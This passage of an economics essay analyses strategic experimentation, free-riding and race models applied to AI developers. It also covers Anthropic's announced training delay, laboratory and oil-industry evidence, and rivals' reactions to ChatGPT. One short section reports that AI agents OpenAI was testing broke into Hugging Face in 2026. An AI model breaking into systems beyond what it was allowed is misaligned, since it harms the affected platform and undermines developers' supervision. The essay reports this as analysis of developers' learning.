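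### When the news is an accident

Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, study players who can switch to a new technology that is either sound or dangerous for all of them. In their example, Airbus went back to an older type of battery for its A350 after a series of incidents in which investigators suspected lithium-ion batteries of causing fires on Boeing's 787.

Suppose a developer's existing technology costs it 1 a year. A new technology costs nothing if it is sound. If it is dangerous, each developer using it has accidents at a rate of λ = 0.5 a year, and each accident costs that developer 6. The discount rate is again r = 0.1.

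Let p be the probability that the new technology is sound. Each developer-year without an accident multiplies the odds that it is sound by e^λ, or about 1.65. If p starts at 0.5, it rises to 0.62 after one accident-free developer-year and 0.92 after five. A single accident reduces p to zero, because in the simplest version of the model a sound technology never causes an accident.

A developer that tries a dangerous technology will have an accident after two years on average and then return to the old one. With later years discounted, this costs it an average of 1.33 a year, compared with 1 if it had never switched. A lone developer should therefore try the new technology if 1.33(1 − p) is less than 1, which means if p is above 0.25. For N developers acting as a team, Keller and Rady's condition is

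1 − p < (r + Nλ)s / [λ(rh + Ns)]

where s is the yearly cost of the old technology and h is the cost of an accident. A team of two would start at any belief above 0.15.

Once a developer starts, each month without an accident gives it more reason to continue. It stops only after an accident, so it never abandons a sound technology, but it may make the mistake of never starting one. In the breakthrough model, by contrast, a run of bad luck could lead a developer to abandon a good project.

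### Letting others run the risk

Free-riding now means keeping the old technology while a rival finds out whether the new one is dangerous. In the symmetric equilibrium, two developers both use the new technology fully only when their belief that it is safe is above 0.52. At a belief of 0.3, a lone developer would switch completely, but each of two developers uses the new technology for only 12% of its operations. If there is no accident, their belief takes about three years to rise from 0.3 to 0.52. A lone developer would reach 0.52 in less than two years, and a team of two would reach it in 11 months.

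If the technology is sound, this free-riding fades, because each month without an accident makes both developers more confident in the technology and leads them to use it more. That prospect also makes them willing to start when a lone developer would not. A developer that gets through the first months safely will encourage its rival to use the technology, and can then learn from the rival's experience as well. This is the encouragement effect, and it appears here even though a single accident is enough to show that the technology is unsound.

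| Arrangement | Lowest belief at which anyone tries the technology |
|---|---|
| One developer alone | 0.25 |
| Two, following the same strategy | 0.21 |
| Two, taking turns | 0.17 |
| Two, acting as a team | 0.15 |

Waiting is less rewarding than it was in the breakthrough model. Suppose that the belief is 0.2 and the developers take turns. In the most unequal equilibrium, A tries the technology first, for four and a half months. If A has no accident, B takes over and runs the risk alone for two years and seven months, until the belief is high enough for both to use it. A expects an average cost of 0.92 a year. B avoids the most dangerous months, but it has to take its own turn if A has no accident, so it expects a cost of 1, the same as if it kept the old technology for ever.

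If sound technologies also fail occasionally, one accident is weaker evidence of danger. If a sound technology fails at a rate of 0.1 a year and a dangerous one at 0.5, an accident lowers developers' belief that the technology is sound from 0.9 to 0.64, and they may reasonably carry on.

The model suits accidents that developers can see and survive. It is little help with a danger that appears only above some level of capability, because years without accidents below that level are no evidence about the danger above it. In the model, the developer that has the accident also suffers all the harm. In the worst cases people fear from AI, one developer's accident would harm everyone and leave nobody to learn from it.

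### A race towards a known danger

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who runs its rival Anthropic, both said they would favor a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why such a pause is hard to arrange.

In their model, two firms advance their technology at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While at least one firm is advancing, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is, and it disappears once both firms have stopped.

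Both firms know the size of this risk from the start, so neither learns anything about the technology. A firm only has to find out whether its rival has stopped, and in the basic version it sees this immediately.

For example, suppose that a firm's progress raises its own profit at a rate of 50% a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 25%. The risk of disaster starts at a rate of 0.2 a year and grows by 40% a year. A firm whose rival has stopped will continue only while its own profit growth exceeds the risk, and the two are equal after 2.3 years. At that point, either firm can stop, knowing that its rival will see this and stop too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that no equilibrium goes beyond this ceiling. They also find a floor, the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. In this example, the floor and the ceiling are the same.

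The ceiling is not a safe level. If the firms could commit to a joint stopping date, they would also take into account the harm each does to the other's profit, and would stop after about seven months. The chance of disaster by then is 12%, compared with 53% by the time they stop in equilibrium.

### The detection lag

If a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay, the firm that stops first falls behind during the delay and is still exposed to the disaster its rival may cause. When the delay is long enough, stopping first is worse than racing, and there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

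An example shows how long a lag this takes. The effects on profit are the same as before, but the risk is constant at 1 a year and the discount rate is 0.1. The risk exceeds the gain from continuing, so both firms would stop immediately if each could instantly see whether the other had stopped. Each could then expect profits worth ten times its current yearly profit, compared with 1.2 times if both race forever and 0.7 times for a firm that stops without its rival ever noticing.

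Because a joint stop is worth so much, perpetual racing is an equilibrium only if the average lag exceeds 15 years. But this threshold is very sensitive to the assumptions. With a risk of 0.55 a year and a discount rate of 0.3, an average lag of just over two years is enough.

Even when racing forever is an equilibrium, there are other equilibria in which the firms stop. If the lag is short and some further conditions hold, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would rather stop second. Both therefore keep racing for a while, and the race overshoots the ceiling by an amount roughly proportional to the lag.

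### Trust, and when faster detection makes stopping harder

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm doubt whether its rival is rational. An irrational rival in their model never stops, whatever it sees. With the risk at 1 a year, the discount rate at 0.1 and an average lag of two years, their formulas give three zones:

- If each firm thinks there is less than a 9% chance that its rival is rational, neither firm stops in any equilibrium.
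- Between 9% and 17%, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately and another in which nobody ever stops.
- Above 17%, a firm will stop first if its rival seems too likely to hold out. Two rational firms may still race for ever, but the chance of this shrinks quickly as trust grows. At a trust level of 50%, it is at most about 4%.

These thresholds are low because the danger is severe. With the milder risk of 0.55 a year and the discount rate of 0.3, both firms race forever if trust is below 31%, even when each sees the other's actions instantly.

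Increasing transparency can at first make firms less likely to stop, and then more likely. Two rational firms can both stop on an agreed date, or one can stop first and rely on the other to follow. If they agree on a date, each is tempted to keep racing until it sees whether the other has stopped. Fast detection shortens that wait, so neither firm keeps the agreement. But fast detection also means that a rational rival will soon follow a firm that stops first.

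The following table shows both effects at a trust level of 8%, with gains in multiples of current yearly profit. Either way of stopping also carries an expected loss of 0.40 from falling behind a rival that never stops.

| Average detection lag | Expected gain from keeping to an agreed stop instead of checking | Expected gain from stopping first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.47 | 0.08 | An agreed stop can work |
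| 1 year | 0.25 | 0.28 | Nobody stops |
| 6 months | 0.15 | 0.41 | Stopping first is worthwhile |

A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore undermine an agreement that would have held under poor monitoring. This happens only when trust is low. If each firm were 50% sure of the other, stopping first would be worthwhile at any of these lags.

### Pacing instead of stopping

Real developers can slow down without stopping, and can speed up again later. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. There is no danger while the leading firm's capabilities stay at or below the level safety research can handle. Above that level, there is a known risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and the risk continues even if the leader pauses. As in Fudenberg and Koh's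 earlier paper, the firms respond to each other's conduct and have nothing to learn about the hazard.

The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves to match safety research. Suppose safety research advances at half the firms' maximum speed, progress affects profits as before, and the risk above the safe level is constant. Whether racing or pacing is an equilibrium depends on the size of that risk.

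If the risk is below 0.125 a year, pacing is not an equilibrium. Racing raises both firms' profits enough to make up for the danger, so either firm would abandon a slowdown. Between 0.125 and 0.25, racing and pacing are both equilibria. At a risk of 0.2 a year, for instance, pacing is worth 5.7 times current yearly profit to each firm, while racing is worth only 4 times. But a firm that expects its rival to race regardless will race too, because if it slowed down it would lose its position without removing the danger.

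Above 0.25, unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium, though pacing still is, because a leader would gain by slowing to the safe pace for a while even if its rival kept racing. It would give up profit growth of 0.25 a year to avoid a greater risk of losing everything.

The case for pacing is also stronger when safety research is faster and firms are more patient. But the firms in this model agree on the size of the risk. If one developer estimates it at 0.05 a year and another at 0.3, the first will see no reason to slow down.

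### Why hidden capabilities matter

AI developers use new models internally before releasing them, so rivals see an advance only after a delay. Hiding research results can lead to more experimentation (see the previous section), but hidden progress also gives a developer time to break a slowdown and build a lead before anyone responds.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that an internal model becomes public, and starts to affect profits and risk, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races during this lag keeps its lead even if its rival then races too. The longer the lag, the larger the lead and the greater the temptation to race secretly. In the example, with a discount rate of 0.3, firms can sustain pacing only at the following lags.

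| Risk above the safe level, per year | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| below 0.125 | none |
| 0.13 | just under 3 months |
| 0.15 | 14 months |
| 0.20 | 4.5 years |
| 0.25 or more | any |

Secrecy therefore does the most damage when pacing is only slightly better than racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, work inside them and report on unreleased models. This would shorten the lag without requiring earlier releases.

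### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects.

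This delay is closer to pacing than to a permanent stop. Rivals learned of it from Anthropic's announcement, up to a month after the run would have begun, and they can't easily check it. If the delay is real, it also sets Anthropic back against its rivals. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

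The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but thought it did not go far enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, explains that the group thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. That is far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement.

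Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, because research would continue with a model only slightly behind the new one. The estimate uses a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project and excludes the six-week delay in training.

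Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk expressed support soon after Amodei first called for slower progress in September. As of December 5, no rival appears to have announced a matching delay, though five days is too short to show whether any will. In July, 1,386 employees of the leading companies had already written in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown.

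### An accident at a rival

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people became far more alarmed as the details came out. Their alarm was partly about the technology, including how capable the models were and how hard they would be to align, and partly about how well developers supervise their models. Other developers should worry about their own systems if the technology was the cause, but they have less reason to if the cause was one company's poor supervision.

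There is little sign that the break-in changed other developers' training plans. The employees' statement came out before the debate over the incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that his first concern was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. Anthropic's delay is the clearest change of plan by a rival, and Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused it. The break-in may have made a slowdown easier to defend in public, but the delay is weak evidence that developers learn from one another's accidents as Airbus did from Boeing's.

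## Evidence from laboratories and other industries

When a rival advances, a developer learns something about the technology and also faces a stronger competitor. Most industries mix these two effects, but experiments can separate them. Subjects in bandit experiments learn from one another without competing, while those in race experiments compete but have nothing to learn about feasibility. Oil exploration is closer to the bandit experiments, because a company that holds a drilling licence can watch its neighbours without fearing that they will drill its site first.

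### Free-riding in the laboratory

Hoelzemann and Klein designed *Bandits in the lab* to directly test the model of Keller and colleagues. They put 100 students in Sydney into groups of two or three. Each student could switch at any moment between a safe option, which paid 10 points a second, and a risky project with a 0.5 chance of being feasible. A feasible project paid 2,500 points about once every 100 seconds. Each group played six games, which ended at random times and lasted two minutes on average.

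In half the groups, the project was feasible for everyone or for no one. In the other half, the computer drew each member's project separately, so a partner's results were irrelevant. All students could see their partners' choices and earnings, and both halves played with the same random draws. Differences between the halves should therefore come from the chance to learn from others.

| | Pairs, shared project | Pairs, separate projects | Threes, shared project | Threes, separate projects |
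|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the project at beliefs where theory predicts free-riding | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Time spent on it at higher beliefs, where full effort is always best | 68% | 90% | 63% | 93% |
| Time with exactly one member working on it | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Plays with a single cut-off | 29% | 83% | 33% | 79% |
| Switches per player per game | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

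The first row is good evidence of free-riding. The third and fifth rows fit the turn-taking equilibria. Eye tracking also showed that students in pairs directed 39% of their glances at their partner's results when the project was shared, compared with 14% when it was not.

But the students also held back at high beliefs, where waiting made no sense. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that they may have been trying to free-ride when it was worthwhile but misjudged which beliefs made it so. The results for pairs support this, because sharing a project reduced effort more in the range where theory predicts free-riding, but the results for groups of three do not.

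The students were worse at stopping. In theory, everyone should have abandoned the project once the belief fell to 0.23. Below that level, students with separate projects still spent between 66% and 76% of their time on them, and students with a shared project spent between 33% and 51%. The encouragement effect can't explain this, because the students who had nothing to learn from their partners persisted more. Only two of the six games allowed this comparison, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

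The groups had little reason to look for the best equilibrium, in which all members work at full effort until they reach the cut-off. In groups of two, it paid each player only about 10 points more than taking turns, and in groups of three, about 15 points more. Those gains were worth about 10 to 15 Australian cents. The experiment shows that people free-ride and take turns without being told to, but it is weak evidence about whether companies would settle for the same arrangement with billions of dollars at stake.

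### Relying on someone else to experiment

Waiting makes sense only if somebody else is likely to experiment. In *Be My Guinea Pig*, Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2009) tested whether people take this into account. Fifty-two students played 20 rounds in pairs, with two periods in each round. In each period, a player took either a sure amount of money or three draws from an urn with an unknown share of red balls, each worth $5. Both players saw the results of the first period before choosing again.

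With nothing known about the urn, three draws are worth $7.50 on average. Each player could instead take a sure amount of $4, $8 or $12, and knew the other's amount. A player offered $4 should draw in the first period, and a player offered $12 should not. A player offered $8 should take the money and watch if the other player was offered $4, since that player will draw. If the other player was offered $12, the $8 player should draw, because nobody else will and the information is worth more than the 50 cents that drawing costs on average.

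The $8 players drew 22% of the time against a $4 player and 47% of the time against a $12 player, whereas the model predicts 0% and 100%. They considered whether the other player would supply the information, but they experimented far too little when they had to supply it themselves.

These mistakes cost players little. According to the paper's formulas, a player offered $8 lost an average of 36 cents by drawing unnecessarily and 75 cents by failing to draw. Players made few mistakes when more was at stake. Those offered $4 drew 95% of the time, and those offered $12 drew only 2% of the time.

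The same team's published article, *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab* (Boyce, Bruner and McKee, 2016), attributes the shortage of experimentation to errors and somewhat pessimistic prior beliefs rather than to dislike of risk. The experimenters had not told the students how likely each mix of balls was, so the students had to form their own prior beliefs. Hoelzemann and Klein avoided this problem by announcing the odds.

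Boyce and colleagues also found that players who drew in the first period were about 20 percentage points more likely to draw in the second, even after allowing for what the draws had revealed. A company may likewise persist with a failing method partly because it chose that method in the first place, which makes persistence weaker evidence that the company has had good results.

### Waiting for a neighbour to drill

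Oil companies face the same choice with much more money at stake. Hendricks and Porter, in *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts* (1996), studied leases in the Gulf of Mexico that the US government sold between 1954 and 1980. A company had five years to start exploring its tract before the lease went back to the government. An unsuccessful well could cost millions of dollars, and only about half of the explored tracts were commercially viable. Neighbouring tracts often had similar geology, so companies could learn from each other's wells.

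Hendricks and Porter model the wait as a war of attrition, a game in which each side hopes that the other will give in first. Let V be what a company expects to earn by drilling now, W what it expects if it can see a neighbour's result first, and β the value today of 1 received next quarter. The company is indifferent between drilling and waiting one more quarter when the chance q that its neighbour drills satisfies

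V = β[qW + (1 − q)V]

Suppose a well is equally likely to earn 10 or lose 6, and the neighbour's well would reveal which. The expected value of drilling without that information, V, is 2. The expected value after seeing the neighbour's result, W, is 5, because a company that has seen a bad result doesn't drill. If waiting a quarter reduces the value of future income by 2.5%, each company is willing to wait even when the chance that the other will drill that quarter, q, is only 1.7%. If both drill with that probability each quarter, there is about a 52% chance that neither has drilled when the last of the 20 quarters begins. In that case, both drill at once and neither learns from the other.

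Drilling on the leases roughly followed this pattern. The share of remaining tracts that companies drilled fell over most of the five years and then rose sharply in the last few quarters. The early wells also fit the model, since a company that is very optimistic about its tract gains little by waiting. The company's bid for its own tract was the best predictor of drilling at first, but results from neighbouring tracts became more important later.

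A deadline could produce a late rush even if companies ignored their neighbours, for example if managers put off expensive decisions. But companies were probably not waiting for a better oil price, because real prices barely changed during most of the period. The growing influence of neighbours' wells also points to learning. Coordination seems unlikely, because it would have led companies to finish sooner in areas with few tracts, and Hendricks and Porter found almost the same timing in small and large areas.

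They also present some evidence that companies delayed drilling less where a few of them held most of the leases. The free-riding models predict this, because a company with many tracts in an area can use the information from its first well on all its other tracts.

### What free-riding cost in the North Sea

Hodgson (2024), in *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry*, estimates the cost of such waiting from data on wells in the British North Sea from 1964 to 1990. The government kept the data from each exploration well confidential for about five years, but information leaked. Hodgson estimates that companies had a 64% chance of learning the results of a rival's well.

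When information leaks only partially, companies can suffer from both problems the theory describes. They may wait for results they expect to see, and they may drill in places a rival already knows are poor. Hodgson simulated removing each problem in turn.

| Simulated change | Effect on the industry's surplus |
|---|---|
| Remove the incentive to free-ride | +52% |
| Let companies see all results, with the incentive to free-ride unchanged | +24% |
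| Publish well data immediately, with companies free to respond | +28% |
| Group each company's licences together | +4% |

Without free-riding, companies would have explored about a year and a half earlier. The third row describes a policy that a government could adopt. Publishing at once encourages companies to wait, but in these simulations the gain from better-placed wells outweighed the harm from waiting. Keeping data secret for longer than the actual rule of five years would also have helped, with the best results at about seven and a half years.

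These figures are estimates from a model fitted to the drilling records, since nobody has observed the North Sea without free-riding. They depend on simplifying assumptions about what each company believed its rivals would do. Still, the size of the first effect suggests that waiting can be costly in a real industry.

Finding oil also differs from finding a method. Hodgson cites two studies of fracking, in which companies had to learn what mixture of water, sand and chemicals worked best. Steck (2018) found significant free-riding. Covert (2015) found that companies did not actively experiment when they were unsure of the best mixture. These findings are compatible because free-riding would reduce experimentation.

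### Learning or weaker competition

A rival's failure can discourage a company, because the technology looks less promising, or encourage it, because it has one fewer competitor. Which effect is stronger depends on what the two companies' projects have in common.

Suppose two companies are each testing a drug for the same disease. The first to succeed will earn 100, or each will get 50 if both succeed together. Each drug has a 25% chance of success. If the drugs work in unrelated ways, a rival's failure raises a company's expected prize from 21.9 to 25.

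Now suppose that both drugs rely on the same biological mechanism, which has a 0.5 chance of being sound. If the mechanism is sound, each drug has a 0.5 chance of working. A company's expected prize then falls from 18.75 to 16.7 when its rival fails, because the failure makes the mechanism less likely to be sound, and this outweighs the benefit of having the market to itself.

If companies tend to drop their own projects after a rival's failure, what they learn from it must affect them more than the weaker competition does. If they carry on, they may still have learned something discouraging, because weaker competition could have offset it. A good test would compare how companies respond when the failed project shared only a market with their own and when it also shared a technology.

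In oil exploration, a neighbour's dry well doesn't reduce competition for a company's own tract, so the company reacts mostly to what it learns from the well, unless the two tracts lie over one pool. Lin (2019), in *Do Firms Interact Strategically?*, points out that a neighbour's drilling in the Gulf of Mexico can both provide useful information and take some of the same oil. A company then has a reason to wait for the information and a reason to hurry before the oil is taken, so a study that measures only the combined effect could find little reaction even if both effects were strong.

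### Open and closed contests

The oil companies were looking for separate deposits, but in much research one success is also the starting point for the next. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) examined 6.8 million solutions to 6,700 tasks in nine fields, including superconductors, protein structures, data-science contests and Formula 1 racing. One of its datasets covers 10,439 algorithms for 385 AI tasks.

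One study measured the effect of openness in a series of 19 programming contests. Everyone could see the leading solutions throughout the early contests, but the organisers hid them for the first two days of later ones. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many new records as closed phases over the same length of time.

Yin and Wang propose that anyone who can see the leading solution can improve one part of it, while everyone else has to beat it from a worse starting point. Data-science contests with hidden solutions fit this explanation. The current record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while other contestants' rate fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of attempts.

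Openness also invites free-riding, but in these contests the benefit of building on other people's work seems to have been greater, as in Li's model of cumulative discovery. The figure of 2.3 is uncertain because the millions of solutions come from only 19 contests. The organisers did not assign openness at random, and within a contest the closed phase always came first. The figure is also based on the number of records, not their size. A contestant can set a record by copying the leader and making a tiny improvement, so 2.3 times as many records may not mean 2.3 times as much progress.

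### Why a long wait predicts a longer one

In all nine fields, the more attempts had followed the last record, the more additional attempts the next one tended to take. We would expect this if going without a breakthrough is evidence that a project is infeasible. In the running example, a lone developer's chance of a breakthrough in the next year falls from 20% at the start to 11% after two years without one and 5% after four, even though feasible projects have not become any harder.

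Yin and Wang propose a different cause. In their model, each attempt either starts from scratch or changes one component of the best solution so far. When someone improves a component, the search moves on to another that may still be easy to improve. Records therefore come in bursts, followed by long gaps when the current solution is hard to improve.

If Q attempts have passed since the last record, their model puts the chance that the next one will take at least w more at about

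1 / (1 + w/Q)

This holds when w is small compared with the total number of attempts. For example, after 100 attempts without a record, there is about an even chance that the next record will take at least 100 more.

A Bayesian observer can reach the same formula without this model. If the success rate is constant but unknown, and the observer's prior for it is an exponential distribution, which makes low rates more likely than high ones, the forecast after a long silence is almost exactly the one above. We therefore can't tell from the correlation between waits whether a long silence means that the task was always hard or that contestants have used up the easy improvements.

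Other causes are possible. Some tasks may be close to the best achievable score. The strongest contestants may leave when progress slows, or a new public record may set off a burst of small improvements by people who copy it. A drop in effort alone would not explain the pattern, because Yin and Wang count attempts, not months.

Under any of these explanations, someone following AI benchmarks should expect a long gap between improvements to continue for a while. The explanations differ on whether the gap is also a reason to give up on the underlying method. If contestants have only run out of easy improvements to the current solution, a fresh approach could start a new burst of progress.

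### Races with nothing to learn

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied pure competition. The 340 people who completed their online experiment played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, a player chose safe development, which moved it forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and earned it 1.4 points more. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. When it ended, the player in front won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

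A winner could also suffer a setback and lose everything. This risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Both players knew these rules from the start, so they learned nothing new about the technology from each other's progress.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would play safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. They added the 10% group later, and their account of it is inconsistent: according to a figure caption, there was less unsafe play in that group than in the other two, but the regressions suggest there was more.

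The rules may explain why the maximum risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, one unsafe round is enough to win. Even in the group with a 90% maximum risk, that round carries only a 10% risk of a setback. A player who takes it can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 from playing safe throughout and sharing the prize.

The two findings that drew attention came from exploratory analysis, which the researchers chose after seeing that their predictions had failed:

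- **Copying the opponent.** Players who had just played safe were more likely to switch if their opponent had just played unsafe. Their odds of playing unsafe were about 1.9 times as high in the main analysis. In the type of model registered in advance, they were only 1.3 times as high, just short of statistical significance.
- **Falling behind.** After a round in which both had played safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of playing unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. After a round in which only the player itself had been unsafe, the estimate pointed the other way.

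The second finding is also harder to interpret than the paper's title implies. In the game, only winners and players who tie can suffer a setback, so a player with little hope of catching up earns 1.4 extra points from each unsafe round at almost no risk. Some trailing players may have taken risks because the rules made it profitable, rather than because they feared losing. Real developers face a different situation, since cutting corners can cause an accident whether they are leading or trailing.

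In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues ran the same race with seven language models as players. They describe all their findings as exploratory. In the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Each model also played in a narrower range of ways than people did. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on the gap between the players.

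A valid move does not prove that a model understands the game. Pham and colleagues tested understanding in an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time.

They also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 33% of the time when last and 20% when leading, which resembles the finding about people who fell behind. But when the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the pattern reversed, and the model played unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. If a short description in the prompt can reverse the effect of falling behind, these simulations are a poor guide to how real companies would react to a rival's lead.

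## What changed after ChatGPT

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google declared an emergency within weeks, and by autumn 2023 AI researchers expected human-level AI 13 years sooner than they had in mid-2022. Rivals could learn from the release whether the technology worked, how much it might earn, and what OpenAI was prepared to do with it. In the bandit model, only the first of these beliefs, about feasibility, changes.

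### What outsiders learned from the release

Most of the method behind ChatGPT was public before its release. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT* describes training the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. OpenAI had trained an earlier model, InstructGPT, with the same methods, except for some details of how it collected the data. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* describes another new OpenAI model, also built on InstructGPT, released at about the same time. A rival that had followed this work already had good reason to think such a chatbot was feasible.

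Before ChatGPT, rivals knew much less about demand. ChatGPT had over a million users in less than a week, according to AIwire's *OpenAI’s New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022). OpenAI had put a familiar kind of model in a simple, free chat window, and the public responded as it had not to earlier models. The number of users was better evidence of interest than of profit, since each answer cost OpenAI money for computing and users paid nothing.

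News about demand can affect a company's decision to invest more than news about feasibility. Suppose a company earns 1 a year from its safe option, is 95% sure that a chatbot is feasible, and expects a feasible one to earn 1 a year. The chatbot is then worth 0.95 a year on average, so the company doesn't build it. Proof of feasibility would raise this to 1, which is still no better than the safe option. But if the company learns that demand is high enough for a feasible chatbot to earn 3 a year, the project is worth 2.85 and the company should start at once. An observer who saw only the sudden spending might wrongly conclude that the company had learned that the technology worked.

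The release also gave rivals reason to expect OpenAI to keep releasing imperfect systems instead of holding them back until they were reliable. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a step in "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing successive models and learning from how people use them. It said the preview was free so that it could get users' feedback (OpenAI, 2022).

### How rivals reacted

The main events of the next nine months were as follows.

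| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 21 | *The New York Times* reports a "code red" at Google |
| January 23, 2023 | Microsoft announces a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI |
| February 6 | Google announces its own chatbot, Bard |
| February 7 | Microsoft adds a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and the Chinese search company Baidu announces Ernie Bot |
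| March 14 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model |
| March 16 | Baidu demonstrates Ernie Bot |
| March 21 | Google opens Bard to users in the United States and Britain |
| April 10–11 | The Chinese companies SenseTime and Alibaba present chatbots |
| August 31 | Baidu opens Ernie Bot to the general public |

*A New Chat Bot Is a 'Code Red' for Google's Search Business* (Grant and Metz, 2022) compared Google's declaration of a "code red" to pulling the fire alarm. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, reportedly took teams off existing projects to build AI products. An unnamed executive called the response to chatbots "make or break" for the company, according to *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance* (Hemmadi, 2022). Google also turned to its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who met executives to discuss its AI strategy, according to *Google called on cofounders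 Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* (Tabahriti).

Google announced Bard less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and Baidu demonstrated Ernie Bot after fifteen weeks. Neither could have built a large language model from nothing in that time, and both had been developing such models for years. The speed of these launches suggests that the main change was in the companies' willingness to present a model to the public, not in their beliefs about whether one could be built.

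Microsoft's investment is less clearly a reaction to ChatGPT. Microsoft had backed OpenAI since 2019, and the two companies were already discussing more funding before the release. ChatGPT may have made the deal larger or quicker, but Microsoft would probably have invested anyway.

Chinese companies had a particular reason to follow OpenAI, which did not offer ChatGPT in China. A Chinese developer could arrive months later and still enter an open home market, so the follower's share was much higher there than in the United States. Dozens of Chinese companies presented models in 2023. Baidu waited five months between demonstrating its chatbot and opening it to the public, partly because China's rules for public chatbots did not take effect until August.

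### Why Google moved second

Google had a chatbot that could have rivalled ChatGPT. The first explanation for its delay in releasing it is that, as Android Authority noted, the chatbot might have taken revenue from Google's advertising business. Das and colleagues showed that a company with a valuable safe option has less reason to experiment, and Google's safe option, advertising, was one of the most profitable businesses in the world.

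Their model leaves out this loss of existing revenue. Suppose a search company earns 10 a year. If it alone launches a chatbot, it loses 3 in advertising and gains 1 from the chatbot, leaving 8. If only its rival launches one, it loses 4, leaving 6. If both do, it loses 4 and gains 1, leaving 7. The company should therefore wait until its rival launches, then launch too. It can reverse its decision without learning anything new about the technology.

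The second explanation comes from Awaya and Krishna's model of a race between an established firm and a start-up, in which the better-informed firm learns little from watching its rival. Google's researchers had tested their own chatbots and knew that these systems confidently made false statements. If they had concluded that the public would not accept such a product, OpenAI's persistence would have given them little reason to reconsider, since OpenAI had no better evidence than they did. When ChatGPT attracted a million users, Google gained a kind of evidence that its internal tests could not have produced.

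The second explanation fits less well. In Awaya and Krishna's model, an established firm that receives bad news abandons the project, but Google kept developing its chatbot without releasing it. Google's quick response doesn't help to choose between the explanations, because a company protecting its advertising business would move quickly once a rival threatened it, and so would a company that had just learned it had misjudged the public.

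Google's internal forecasts from before November 2022 would be much better evidence. If Google expected heavy use and a loss of advertising revenue, it was protecting its safe option. If it expected few people to use a chatbot that made mistakes, it was relying too much on its own information. It would also help to know whether Google kept chatbots out of products without advertising.

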